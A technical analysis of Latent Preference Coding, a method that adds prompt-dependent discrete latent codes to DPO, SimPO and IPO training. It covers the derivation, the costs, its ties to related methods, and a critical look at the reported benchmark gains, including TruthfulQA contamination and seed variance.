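| Weight c at τ = 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.000 |

This draw selects code 2 although code 1 is twice as likely. At a temperature of 0.1, nearly all the weight is on one code, and at 5 the weights are nearly equal. At any temperature above zero, a slightly higher probability for code 1 gives it a slightly higher weight, so gradients can reach the network that produced the probabilities. Low temperatures make these gradients noisy, so Jang and colleagues started with a high temperature and lowered it during training, though never to zero.

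### From posterior to prior during training

LPC draws one set of weights from the prior and one from the posterior, blends them, and uses the result to combine the codes:

z = Σ_k c_k e_k, where c = g · c_prior + (1 − g) · c_posterior

If the prior's draw is the τ = 1 weights in the table and the posterior's draw is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the blend at g = 0.25 is 0.684, 0.217 and 0.099. The vector z is the sum of the three code vectors, weighted by those blended values.

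The number g rises linearly from 0 to 1 over training. Gong and colleagues argue that the posterior gives more accurate guidance early on because it is conditioned on the outcome. But a policy trained only with the posterior's z could come to rely on information that is missing when it writes an answer. Variational preference learning uses only the KL term to close that gap. LPC also closes it directly, because by the end of training the policy uses only weights that the prior predicts from the prompt.

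Once the schedule brings g to 1, the loss term for predicting choices no longer depends on the posterior. Only the KL term then trains the posterior network, and it rewards agreement with the prior. The posterior therefore matters mainly in the early and middle stages of training. Gong and colleagues' experiments do not include a run with g held fixed or with the posterior removed, so it is unclear how much the schedule or the posterior contributes.

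### Where z enters, and what it costs

The policy adds z to the last hidden state just before the output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

π_θ(y_t | x, z, y_<t) = softmax(LMHead(h_t + z))

LMHead is the output layer, y_<t is the response so far, and h_t is the hidden state from which the model predicts the next token y_t.

Adding z at the last layer keeps the extra computation small. In training, z depends on hidden states at the ends of both responses, so the model has to process both before z can be computed. If z entered at an early layer, the model would have to process both responses again. At the last layer, only the output scores remain to be calculated. LPC therefore runs the language model twice per pair, once on the prompt with the winner and once on the prompt with the loser, as DPO does. Either run also produces the prompt's hidden state h_x, which the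 response cannot affect because these models process text from left to right.

The two new networks and a codebook of 64 vectors have about 51 million parameters, or 0.6% as many as an 8-billion-parameter model, if each network has one hidden layer of 4,096 units. The preprint does not give the layer width. Gong and colleagues call the overhead negligible, which is plausible given these counts, though they report no timings.

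To generate a response, the policy reads the prompt, the prior network computes its K probabilities, and the program draws z once and keeps it fixed for every token. The posterior network is not used. The same prompt can get a different z each time, which adds to the usual randomness in choosing tokens.

### One fixed shift of token scores

The rest of this section describes consequences of the policy equation that Gong and colleagues do not discuss. These are inferences from the preprint's equations. Neither the preprint nor the conference page for LPC links to code, and an implementation could differ in ways that matter.

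In models such as Llama and Mistral, the output layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W. The scores with z are therefore

W(h_t + z) = W h_t + W z

The term W z contains one number per token in the vocabulary and does not depend on t. It directly raises or lowers a given token's score by the same amount at every position in the response. Some language-model services let users set such adjustments by hand and call them "logit bias". At generation time, LPC amounts to an ordinary policy with a logit bias selected based on the prompt.

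A fixed shift in a token's score changes its probability most where the policy was undecided. If one token's score rises by 1 and the others stay the same, a probability of 50% becomes 73%, but 0.1% becomes only 0.27% and 99% becomes 99.6%. Smaller changes can still have large effects when they apply repeatedly. If a response has a 5% chance of ending after each sentence, it averages 20 sentences. Adding 1 to the score of the end-of-response token raises that chance to 12.5% and cuts the average to 8. One code could therefore shorten responses, and another could produce refusals by favouring words such as "sorry" and "cannot".

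Correctness is harder to control this way, because the shift multiplies the odds between two tokens by the same factor in every context. A shift that favours "56" over "54" helps with 7 × 8 but hurts with 6 × 9. The rest of the network can learn arithmetic, but z cannot directly make it more careful, because the earlier layers never receive z. It affects them only through the words that the shift has already caused the policy to write.

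An experiment by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, suggests that this indirect route can be powerful. They froze a language model and used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a single vector, which they added to the last layer's output at every token. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one, mostly by making "To" more likely as the first word. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about three quarters of that gain. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is more closely related to the models used for LPC, the vector closed only a modest part of the gap.

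The vector in that experiment was the same for every prompt, while LPC's varies. Even so, the experiment shows that adding a vector at this point in the network tends to change how an answer opens. Sinii and colleagues got a larger gain by adding a vector one layer earlier, where the final layer can still transform it according to context. LPC could do the same, but it would have to run that layer again.

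The fixed shift also limits what z can contribute to the reward in DPO. Write s_v for the shift of token v, and π_0 for the policy with z set to zero. Adding z changes the log-probability of a response by

Σ_t [s_(y_t) − log Σ_v π_0(v | x, y_<t) exp(s_v)]

The first term adds up fixed scores for the tokens in the response. The second subtracts roughly the expected score under the policy at each position. A response therefore gains from z if it contains more of the favoured tokens than expected under the policy, which is close to counting words. This gives little basis for telling an honest answer from a dishonest one unless the two differ in vocabulary.

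ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, also uses the prompt to set weights. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a description of software for analysing reward models, ArmoRM's gating network turns the prompt's final hidden state into 19 weights that sum to one. This network is very similar to LPC's prior network, but its weights apply to 19 scores for named objectives, each computed after the model has read the whole response. A high weight on truthfulness can therefore increase the influence of a judgment about the answer's content. However, developers need labels for every objective. ArmoRM's paper, *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), keeps the language model frozen while training the gating network, whereas LPC trains codes, networks and policy together.

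If z enters before the normalisation step that precedes the output layer in these models, the shift would vary in strength, because normalisation divides the hidden state by its overall size, which varies from token to token. The shift would still favour the same tokens throughout.

### What z adds to a policy that reads the prompt

At generation time, the prior network computes z from random noise and h_x, a hidden state of the same language model. A flexible enough policy could therefore learn the same shift in scores without any codebook.

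The noise also does not let LPC produce any distribution of responses that an ordinary policy cannot. Suppose that for an ambiguous prompt, LPC draws a code for short answers half the time and one for detailed answers the other half. An ordinary policy can produce the same mixture by choosing a style in its opening words and continuing in it. In general, averaging π_θ(y | x, z) over z gives a probability distribution over responses to x, and a language model that writes one token at a time can in principle represent any such distribution.

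Any benefit must therefore come from how LPC learns. The codebook may help by making prompts share codes. There are only 64 codes for some 60,000 training prompts, so whatever the model learns about a code from one question about software carries over to every other prompt that uses that code. An ordinary policy also generalises between prompts, but it doesn't have to do so through a small set of codes.

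Another possibility lies in the loss, which averages over z. The model can give one response a 70% chance of being preferred when some codes favor it and the rest favor the other. A single reward can predict 70% only if the gap between the two responses is small. LPC can keep large gaps that differ between codes, so the policy may learn two distinct kinds of good answer where DPO would learn a compromise. This requires the prompt to leave real uncertainty about the code, and the two questions about killing leave hardly any.

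The posterior may also give the prior network a clearer signal early in training than the choices alone would. But under the same design, the policy gains little from using z, because in LPC it can recover the same information from the prompt. Kim and Kim traced posterior collapse in variational preference learning partly to a decoder that could predict choices well enough from the text without z, even though z in their setting held information about the user that was absent from the text. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work in which discrete variables made collapse less common, though that work did not involve preferences.

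A simple test would be to give each prompt the z of an unrelated prompt and see whether the answers get worse. Another would be to train the same network with z computed directly from h_x, without noise or a posterior. If that version did equally well, the improvement would come from the additional output shift and not from inferring hidden factors. The preprint includes neither test, but it does compare the codes with a continuous variable and LPC with plain DPO, SimPO and IPO.

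### How discrete the codes are

The policy receives a weighted sum of all K codes, although Gong and colleagues describe the codes as discrete and their prior and posterior assign probabilities to a finite list. PyTorch's standard function for this kind of sampling, *torch.nn.functional.gumbel_softmax*, also returns soft weights by default, with a temperature (τ) of 1, and gives a single code only on request. The preprint does not state a temperature, which considerably affects how much the codes are blended. With two equally likely codes and τ = 1, the weight on either code is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so 80% of draws give both codes a weight of at least 0.1. At τ = 0.1, only 11% do.

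Soft weights suit cases where several considerations apply at once, such as safety and brevity. But a categorical distribution describes uncertainty about which single code applies. A prior of 50% on each of two codes could mean that a prompt calls for both factors equally, or that it calls for only one and which one is uncertain. LPC uses the same numbers for both, much as variational reward factorization does with a user's weights.

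The noise can also make responses less safe. Maddison and colleagues show that, at any temperature, the probability that a code receives the largest weight equals its original probability. If the prior gives a refusal code a 90% probability for "how can I kill someone", another code will have the largest weight in one response out of ten. Developers could avoid this by using the prior's probabilities as the weights instead of sampling, but the policy would then receive a smoother z than it did in training.

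Soft weights also mean that the training objective may no longer be a true lower bound on the log-probability of the choices. The KL term in LPC compares the two lists of probabilities, but the policy receives blends, and a blend can carry more information than the identity of its largest code. The KL term can therefore penalize that information too little. Jang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their experiments on images of handwritten digits, but they found that training still improved the true bound when they lowered the temperature over time and used single codes for evaluation.

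If LPC used one code at a time, it would need neither Gumbel-softmax nor a posterior network. The model could compute the probability of the choice under each of the K codes and sum these probabilities, weighted by the prior. Maddison and colleagues recommend summing over the options whenever it is feasible. Here it would take little compute, because the codes enter after all the compute-heavy layers and each code's shift W e_k is the same at every position. For 64 codes and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the sums would take about 8 million multiplications per token, compared with about 8 billion for the model itself. Bayes' rule would then give the exact posterior over codes for every pair.

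Discrete codes are easier to inspect than a continuous variable, and a developer could in principle select one by hand. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, 2026) reports switching between preferences in a related model that describes users instead of prompts. LPC's codes are particularly simple to inspect because the shift is fixed. Multiplying a code by W gives a list of the tokens it favours, and comparing these lists would show whether a code stands for something recognisable, such as refusing or being brief, or for a mixture of behaviours with no obvious name.

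## Building the latent variable into DPO, SimPO and IPO

The training loss of Latent Preference Coding (LPC) combines the evidence lower bound with the DPO derivation, repeated for each value of z.

### From the likelihood to a bound

Let f_z be the probability of the recorded choice if z were known, p(y_w ≻ y_l | x, z). Gong and colleagues start from the log-probability of one choice, which averages f_z over the prior:

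log p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = log Σ_z p(z | x) f_z

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(z), short for the posterior q(z | x, y_w ≻ y_l), leaves the total unchanged but turns it into an average over q:

log Σ_z q(z) · [p(z | x) f_z / q(z)]

Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. This is Jensen's inequality, and it gives a lower bound:

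Σ_z q(z) log [p(z | x) f_z / q(z)] = E_q[log f_z] − KL(q ∥ p(z | x))

The right side is the evidence lower bound. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from q to the exact posterior. By Bayes' rule, this posterior is p(z | x) f_z divided by its sum over z.

### A separate reward for each z

The bound says nothing yet about the policy. Gong and colleagues assume that each z has its own reward r_z and its own policy, which maximises

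E[r_z(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ(· | x, z) ∥ π_ref(· | x))

This is DPO's starting point with z added, so the solution has the same form:

r_z(x, y) = β log [π_θ(y | x, z) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z_z(x)

The partition function Z_z(x) now depends on z as well as the prompt. It still cancels, because both responses in a pair are scored under the same z. If they were scored under different values of z, the loss would contain the difference between two intractable sums.

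The reference policy does not depend on z because LPC never gives it z as an input. Gong and colleagues attribute this to its frozen parameters, but a frozen model could still take z as an input. Leaving z out saves computation, since one reference log-probability per response can be used for every code. It also limits how far the whole system can drift. The policy that users see draws z from the prior, and its KL divergence from π_ref is at most the average divergence of the policies for individual codes.

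Write h_z(y) for log [π_θ(y | x, z) / π_ref(y | x)]. Putting the reward into the bound and changing the sign gives the loss for one pair:

LPC-DPO: −E_q[log σ(β h_z(y_w) − β h_z(y_l))] + λ KL(q ∥ p(z | x))

The derivation gives λ = 1. Gong and colleagues add λ afterwards to make training more flexible. They tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and used 0.05.

### An example with two codes

Suppose there are two codes, each with a prior probability of 0.5. Under code 1 the winner's reward is 2 higher than the loser's, and under code 2 it is 1 lower. The probability of the recorded choice is therefore 0.881 under code 1 and 0.269 under code 2. The average is 0.575, so the true log-likelihood is −0.554. The table shows the training objective, which is the loss with its sign reversed, for four possible posteriors.

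| Posterior (code 1, code 2) | E_q[log f_z] | KL from the prior | Objective, λ = 1 | Objective, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (same as prior) | −0.720 | 0 | −0.720 | −0.720 |
| 0.766, 0.234 (Bayes' rule) | −0.404 | 0.149 | −0.554 | −0.412 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | −0.246 | 0.368 | −0.614 | −0.264 |
| 1, 0 | −0.127 | 0.693 | −0.820 | −0.162 |

With λ = 1, the objective never exceeds the true log-likelihood, −0.554, and reaches it only at the exact posterior. A somewhat overconfident posterior of 0.9 and 0.1 gives −0.614. With λ = 0.05, the same posterior gives −0.264, which is above the true log-likelihood, so the objective is no longer a lower bound. It also keeps rising as the posterior becomes more confident.

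### What a small λ does

For any λ, the posterior that maximises the objective is proportional to p(z | x) f_z^(1/λ). With λ = 0.05, the exponent is 20, so the posterior is as confident as if the annotator had made the same choice 20 times under the same code. In the example, code 2 would have a probability of about 5 in 100 billion.

Each pair then trains only the code that already explains it best, much as k-means assigns each data point to its nearest cluster. With the exact posterior, the gradient would be 0.17 on code 2's reward gap and 0.09 on code 1's, so most of the correction would go to code 2, which was wrong. With the overconfident posterior, code 2 gets no correction and code 1 gets 0.12. Training only the best-fitting code encourages codes to specialise, which a developer may want.

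Because the posterior depends on the recorded choice, it can make the codes look better than they are. Suppose one code always favours the longer response and another always favours the shorter one, both with near certainty, and the prior gives each a probability of 0.5. This model has learned nothing about when people want a long answer, but the posterior can put nearly all its weight on whichever code agrees with the recorded choice. With λ = 1, the objective is −0.693, the same as for guessing. With λ = 0.05, it is −0.035, the same as for a model that gives the winner a 97% chance every time.

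A small λ also reduces the penalty on the posterior for differing from the prior, which should make posterior collapse less likely. It does not rule collapse out, since Kim and Kim observed it in variational preference learning with far smaller weights. Gong and colleagues did not report results for λ = 1, so their experiments do not show how the actual bound would perform.

### Blending the prior into z

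The bound requires z to come from the posterior alone. LPC also departs from this requirement by gradually replacing the posterior's code weights with the prior's as g rises from 0 to 1. This limits the problem with the long and short codes because the prior does not depend on the outcome.

To see how the two departures interact, suppose for simplicity that z came from the prior with probability g and from the posterior otherwise. The best posterior would then be proportional to p(z | x) f_z^((1−g)/λ). With λ = 0.05, the exponent starts at 20 and is still 10 halfway through training. It reaches 1, which gives the exact posterior, only when g = 0.95. At g = 1 the exponent is 0 and the best posterior is the prior. LPC mixes the weights within a single z, so these figures are only a rough guide.

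The end of the schedule (g = 1) also changes what the policy learns, because the preference term is then E_p[log f_z], the average of the logarithms, whereas the likelihood is the logarithm of the average. The term is still a lower bound on the likelihood, but a looser one (−0.720 in the example).

The difference matters most for prompts on which people disagree. Suppose annotators split evenly between two responses. Two equally likely codes with reward gaps of +2 and −2 predict this split exactly, and so do two codes with gaps of zero. The log-likelihood is −0.693 per choice in both cases, but the average of the logarithms is −1.127 for the opposed codes and −0.693 for those with zero gaps. Late in training, the loss therefore pushes codes that are plausible for the same prompt towards the same preference, which makes it harder for them to represent two distinct kinds of good answer.

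The learning rate schedule moderates this effect. Gong and colleagues raise the learning rate over the first 10% of training and then lower it linearly. If it ends at zero, about 72% of the learning rate summed over all steps falls in the first half of training, when the posterior has the larger share of z.

### The SimPO version

SimPO defines its reward without a reference policy, so the version with a latent variable needs the bound but not the DPO derivation:

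LPC-SimPO: −E_q[log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x, z) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x, z) − γ)] + λ KL(q ∥ p(z | x))

Any loss of the form −log f can replace DPO's because the bound relies on Jensen's inequality, which only requires the f_z inside the logarithm to be positive.

SimPO's f is not a true probability of a choice between two options, because the margin γ lowers the score of whichever response won. With equal rewards and γ = 1, f is 0.27 for either winner, so the two values sum to 0.54 rather than 1. Treating the remaining 0.46 as the probability of a tie would make the bound a proper likelihood bound for a model with three outcomes.

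### The IPO version

IPO has a squared loss, which is not minus the logarithm of a choice probability. Gong and colleagues replace the preference term and keep the KL term from the DPO version:

LPC-IPO: E_q[(h_z(y_w) − h_z(y_l) − 1/(2τ))²] + λ KL(q ∥ p(z | x))

They acknowledge that they cannot derive this KL term rigorously. If IPO's squared error is simply averaged over the prior, there is no logarithm outside the average to which Jensen's inequality could be applied, so no KL term appears.

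Defining f as e^(−loss) forces the loss into the required form, but the resulting bound is on log E_p[e^(−loss)], which is not the log-likelihood of anyone's choices. The loss also has no natural scale. Multiplying a squared error by 10 leaves its minimum unchanged but cuts the relative weight of the KL term tenfold.

With Gong and colleagues' settings, the KL term is a real constraint on the posterior in the DPO version, but it has almost no influence in the IPO version until the gaps between the two log-ratios are close to their target. They used τ = 0.01 for IPO, which sets that target at 50. For a policy that still matches the reference, the squared loss is 2,500, compared with 0.69 for DPO. With 64 codes and a uniform prior, the KL divergence is at most 4.16, so with λ = 0.05 the penalty is at most 0.21. If one code gives a gap of 20 and another a gap of 21, their IPO losses are 900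 and 841. The difference of 59 is far larger than the maximum penalty, so the penalty does little to stop the posterior from concentrating on the better code. In DPO with β = 0.1, the same difference in gaps changes the loss by less than 0.1, which the KL penalty can outweigh.

### Conditions for other losses

For a different offline loss to have the same justification, it must meet four conditions:

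- It is a sum of separate losses for each comparison, so that each comparison can have its own z.
- It scores all responses in a comparison under the same z, and any terms that cancel in the ordinary derivation still cancel for each z.
- e^(−loss) is the probability of the recorded outcome, so the probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to one.
- The KL term has a weight of 1, and the loss has not been rescaled.

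Losses that fail the last two conditions can still be useful for training, but the objective is then a heuristic. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) places DPO, IPO and SLiC in one family of losses that depend on the gap between two responses. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the gap exceeds a margin δ. The table shows the sum of e^(−loss) for "the first response wins" and e^(−loss) for "the second response wins". If e^(−loss) were a choice probability, this sum would always be 1.

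| Loss | Sum when the gap is 0 | Sum when the gap is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SimPO, γ = 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 1.56 | 0.11 |
| Hinge loss, δ = 1 | 0.74 | 1.05 |

Only DPO passes this test. SimPO's sum stays below 1, so the remaining probability can be assigned to a tie, but this does not work for IPO or the hinge loss. The full SLiC-HF loss, as Liu and colleagues give it, also includes a term that raises the probability of a good response. This term causes no difficulty because it is a negative log probability.

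Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, get round the problem by dividing e^(−loss) by the sum over both outcomes. This turns any pairwise loss into a choice probability:

p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(loss if y_l had won − loss if y_w had won)

Normalising leaves DPO's formula unchanged. For IPO the squares cancel, which gives σ((2/τ)(h(y_w) − h(y_l))). This is DPO's formula with β = 2/τ, so the normalised version loses the finite target that distinguishes IPO from DPO. Cao and colleagues note that their objective can differ from the original one for losses like IPO's.

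### Latent variables for label errors

In RE-PO, by Cao and colleagues, the latent variable z instead indicates whether a preference label is correct, and its prior is the annotator's reliability. Because z has only two values, Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior without a posterior network. Suppose an annotator is 90% reliable and the current policy implies a 20% chance that the recorded winner is the better response. The label is then correct with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. Training gives the recorded order a weight of 0.69 and the reverse order 0.31. It then sets each annotator's reliability to the average probability that their labels are correct.

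Cao and colleagues combined RE-PO with DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO, a variant that also directly raises the probability of the winning response. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points across all eight combinations of method and model. Label smoothing, which assigns every label the same small chance of being wrong, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight.

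LPC can use an unusual choice as evidence that a different factor matters, while RE-PO assumes one correct preference and treats the choice as a probable mistake. RE-PO would therefore give a low reliability score to someone with consistent but unusual tastes. *PLC-DPO* (2026) also infers the state of each label during DPO training but adds a third possibility, that neither response is better.

### Mixtures of expert policies

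*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) is more closely related to LPC. Its z selects one of K expert policies, which are either separate models or separate output layers on a shared model. It uses the same bound as LPC, but the exact posterior has a closed form, so the bound is tight. In one version, a network predicts each expert's weight from the prompt, and training moves these predictions towards the posterior.

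Bohne and colleagues define one combined reward for the whole mixture, r = log Σ_k w_k e^(r_k), where r_k is the reward of expert k and w_k is its weight. Each expert maximises its own reward r_k plus a correction. The correction equals r − r_k, so every expert maximises the same combined reward r. Experts that share a reference policy therefore have the same ideal policy, and the theory does not predict that they will specialise. LPC avoids this by giving each z a separate reward to maximise.

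In practice the experts specialised only slightly. Bohne and colleagues trained GPT-2 with three output layers on film-review preferences based on sentiment, informativeness or grammar. For each kind of preference, the average posterior weight on the corresponding layer was between 0.31 and 0.35, close to the one third expected by chance. Compared with DPO, the mixture scored higher on sentiment (0.654 against 0.610) and grammar (0.241 against 0.216) but lower on informativeness (0.326 against 0.363).

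Prompt-dependent weights gave a clearer gain in a test on film and book reviews. The sentiment score rose from 0.648 with DPO to 0.734 for books, and from 0.603 to 0.639 for films. But the researchers had first trained the weighting network to tell film prompts from book prompts, so the factor was not entirely hidden.

### Online training

Gong and colleagues leave online training, in which the policy generates new responses as it learns, to future work. If a reward model r(x, y, z) already exists, the policy can be trained without a bound. The program draws z, generates a response, scores it under the same z and updates the policy. Kim and Kim say their personalised rewards are meant for this, but they test only the reward model.

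*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) takes a simpler approach to online training. It groups users into clusters and keeps a running mean and variance of each cluster's rewards, so that a response's reward is judged against those the cluster usually receives. The method uses the clusters to scale rewards and does not infer z from individual choices through an evidence lower bound.

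## Measured effects of latent codes

Gong and colleagues found that adding latent codes raised the average benchmark score in all nine combinations of model and training loss, typically by about one percentage point. Most of the total improvement comes from four of the 36 individual scores, and 12 scores fell. In their abstract, they describe the improvement as consistent, which is true of the averages but not of the individual scores.

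### Nine comparisons

The three models were Mistral-7B, released in 2023, and Llama3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, both released in 2024. Meta had already trained the Instruct version to follow instructions. Gong and colleagues trained each model on UltraFeedback with DPO, IPO and SimPO, once with the codes of Latent Preference Coding (LPC) and once without. The winner in each pair was the response GPT-4 scored highest overall, and the loser was picked at random from the other three. They trained for one pass over the data, holding out 1,000 prompts for validation and 1,000 for testing.

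The table averages scores on four benchmarks. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain multiple-choice science questions, GSM8K contains school math word problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions.

| Model (average before training) | Loss | Without codes | With codes | Tests with a lower score with codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (52.22) | DPO | 56.73 | 57.81 | TruthfulQA |
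| | IPO | 55.60 | 58.61 | ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy |
| | SimPO | 55.78 | 55.97 | ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy |
| Llama3-8B (55.95) | DPO | 58.33 | 58.92 | None |
| | IPO | 56.72 | 57.18 | ARC-Easy |
| | SimPO | 55.60 | 58.54 | ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, GSM8K |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct (64.24) | DPO | 65.16 | 65.90 | None |
| | IPO | 64.09 | 65.06 | TruthfulQA |
| | SimPO | 65.77 | 67.48 | ARC-Easy, TruthfulQA |

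A developer who tried all three losses and kept the best model would gain 1.9 points from the codes with Mistral-7B, 0.6 with Llama3-8B and 1.7 with Llama3-8B-Instruct.

### Four large gains

Across the nine comparisons, the codes raised scores by an average of 3.3 points on GSM8K and 2.2 on TruthfulQA, and lowered them by 0.1 on ARC-Challenge and 0.2 on ARC-Easy. Gong and colleagues suggest that the ARC tests depend on abilities learned in pretraining, which preference training does little to change. The four largest gains make up about 80% of the total improvement, and the other 32 scores rose by only 0.3 points on average.

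| Score | Before training | Without codes | With codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama3-8B with SimPO | 43.8 | 39.5 | 53.6 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B with IPO | 37.3 | 30.5 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K, Llama3-8B-Instruct with SimPO | 75.7 | 66.8 | 73.6 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B with DPO | 37.3 | 40.1 | 44.3 |

In the top three rows, training without codes made the model worse than it was before training, so avoiding that damage accounts for much of the gain from codes. The TruthfulQA result for Llama3-8B without codes looks especially odd. SimPO without codes lowered that model's score by 4.3 points, but raised the score by 8.2 for Mistral-7B and 9.9 for Llama3-8B-Instruct. With codes, Llama3-8B ended 9.8 points above its starting score, close to the gains the other two models made without codes.

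Poorly chosen settings could produce such baselines. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that DPO's results depend on the combination of learning rate and β, and that good values do not transfer reliably between model sizes or datasets. Gong and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and β = 0.1 for DPO and SimPO. They tried four values of τ for IPO, and three KL weights and six codebook sizes for LPC.

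A β of 0.1 is common for DPO but very low for SimPO, which normally uses 2.0 to 2.5 because its reward is a per-token average rather than a sum. If the winner's average log-probability is 0.5 higher than the loser's, the reward gap is at least 1 with the usual β but only 0.05 with β = 0.1. At the lower value, SimPO pushes almost as hard on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly as on the others. This may be why SimPO without codes did so much damage on GSM8K, where it lowered all three models' scores. The codes could have helped by offsetting the low β, and a better β might have had the same effect.

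### Variation between runs

The DPO results are the best evidence for LPC, because DPO without codes never seriously lowered the models' scores. Adding codes raised 11 of the 12 DPO scores. Gong and colleagues ran each test five times with different random seeds and list the individual DPO results. On GSM8K, for each of the three models, every run with codes scored higher than every run without them.

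| GSM8K with DPO | Five runs without codes | Five runs with codes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.6 to 40.5 | 41.0 to 48.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 54.0 to 54.6 | 54.7 to 55.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 76.8 to 77.2 | 77.5 to 78.2 |

The codes improved Mistral-7B's results on average, but also made the standard deviation across runs about nine times as large. Gong and colleagues do not specify whether each run trained a new model or only repeated the test. If the runs only repeated the test, the spread probably reflects the random draw of z for each prompt, and each row of the table compares a single pair of trained models. If each run trained a new model, the method itself is unstable for Mistral-7B.

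Differences of this size between training losses can be due to chance. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 alternatives by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each, using five seeds. One alternative averaged 4.1 points more than DPO on GSM8K, almost exactly the gain that the codes gave Mistral-7B. A gap that large would arise by chance 1.3% of the time, which is too often to be significant after correcting for 19 comparisons. None of the other alternatives passed the corrected test either. The study did not test LPC, but the same test on LPC's five-run results for Mistral-7B gives a probability of about 4%, and that result is one of 36 comparisons.

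Higher GSM8K scores also may not reflect better mathematical ability. Li found that one model scored 62.9% when the grading program searched its output flexibly for the answer, but 10.7% when the program required the standard format. LPC's codes shift the scores of individual tokens, so they could plausibly teach a model to present its answers in the expected format. Gong and colleagues do not report both kinds of grading, so their results do not rule this out.

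### TruthfulQA questions in the training data

The TruthfulQA scores have a more basic problem, because the training data contain the test's questions. Cui and colleagues included all of them when they built UltraFeedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists this overlap among the cases of contamination that the developers of the Tülu 3 models found by searching for shared eight-word sequences. Gong and colleagues name TruthfulQA as one of their six training sources and do not mention removing it.

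Both versions of each model trained on the same questions, so the overlap between training and benchmark questions does not automatically favour the codes. But the benchmark no longer measures truthfulness on unfamiliar questions, and a method that fits the training data more closely can score higher without being more truthful in general.

Wording may also help a model score well on TruthfulQA. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can partly separate true from false TruthfulQA answers using six surface features, with an AUC of 0.715 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A fixed preference for certain tokens could exploit such differences. The 14-point gain for Llama3-8B is therefore weak evidence that latent codes make models more truthful.

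### Preference accuracy, with discrete and continuous z

Preference accuracy is a more direct test of whether the codes help a model learn preferences. Gong and colleagues measured it on the 1,000 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They also built a version of LPC with a continuous z instead of discrete codes.

| Model | Loss | No z | Discrete codes | Continuous z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 71.9% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
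| | IPO | 74.2% | 74.7% | 73.4% |
| | SimPO | 73.5% | 75.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama3-8B | DPO | 69.3% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| | IPO | 68.0% | 70.6% | 69.7% |
| | SimPO | 69.2% | 71.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 70.1% | 69.9% | 69.7% |
| | IPO | 68.3% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| | SimPO | 74.1% | 73.2% | 72.9% |

The discrete codes raised accuracy in seven of nine comparisons and by 1.3 points on average. With 1,000 test pairs, a single score near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If two models tested on the same pairs rank 15% of them differently, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.2 points. Only the two largest gains, 2.6 points each, would then be more than twice the standard error, a common threshold for a reliable difference. If gains and losses were equally likely, seven or more of nine independent comparisons would show gains 9% of the time. These nine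 comparisons share test pairs, so they are less informative than independent ones.

The two falls are both for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Gong and colleagues suspect that its earlier instruction training leaves less for the codes to add.

GPT-4's labels limit what any method can achieve here. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked UltraFeedback and several similar datasets with a separate reward model, which scored the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. They suggest that some choices are arbitrary or are between nearly identical responses. The models in the table already score in or near that range, so an extra point could come from learning what a prompt calls for or from imitating GPT-4's habits.

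The continuous version is the closest to a control for the extra parameters, because Gong and colleagues left the rest of the framework unchanged. It averaged 71.2%, compared with 71.0% for the version without z and 72.3% for the codes, and it scored below the codes in all nine comparisons. The gain therefore does not seem to come simply from adding a vector to the output.

However, the continuous version may differ from the discrete codes in other ways too. Gong and colleagues describe the continuous latent variable z as "sampled from a standard normal distribution". If that distribution is the same for every prompt, z is pure noise when the model is used, while the codes carry information about the prompt. In a fair test of discreteness, the model would predict the mean and variance of the continuous z from the prompt. There is also no reported baseline that adds networks of equal size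 that read the prompt but have no latent variable.

Gong and colleagues give simplicity and stable training as their main reasons for choosing discrete codes, and describe the advantage in accuracy as small.

### Codebook size

Gong and colleagues varied the codebook size from 8 to 256 codes, using DPO with Llama3-8B. Accuracy peaked at 32 to 64 codes. They suggest that a small codebook cannot represent enough factors, while a large one is hard to use with limited data or leads to overfitting.

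The location of the peak is uncertain because the codes' reported benefit for this model and loss is only 1.5 points, about the standard error of a single score, so neighbouring sizes are hard to tell apart. The best number of codes also depends on the network and the amount of data, and several codes could represent one factor or one code could combine several, so the result is not a count of human values.

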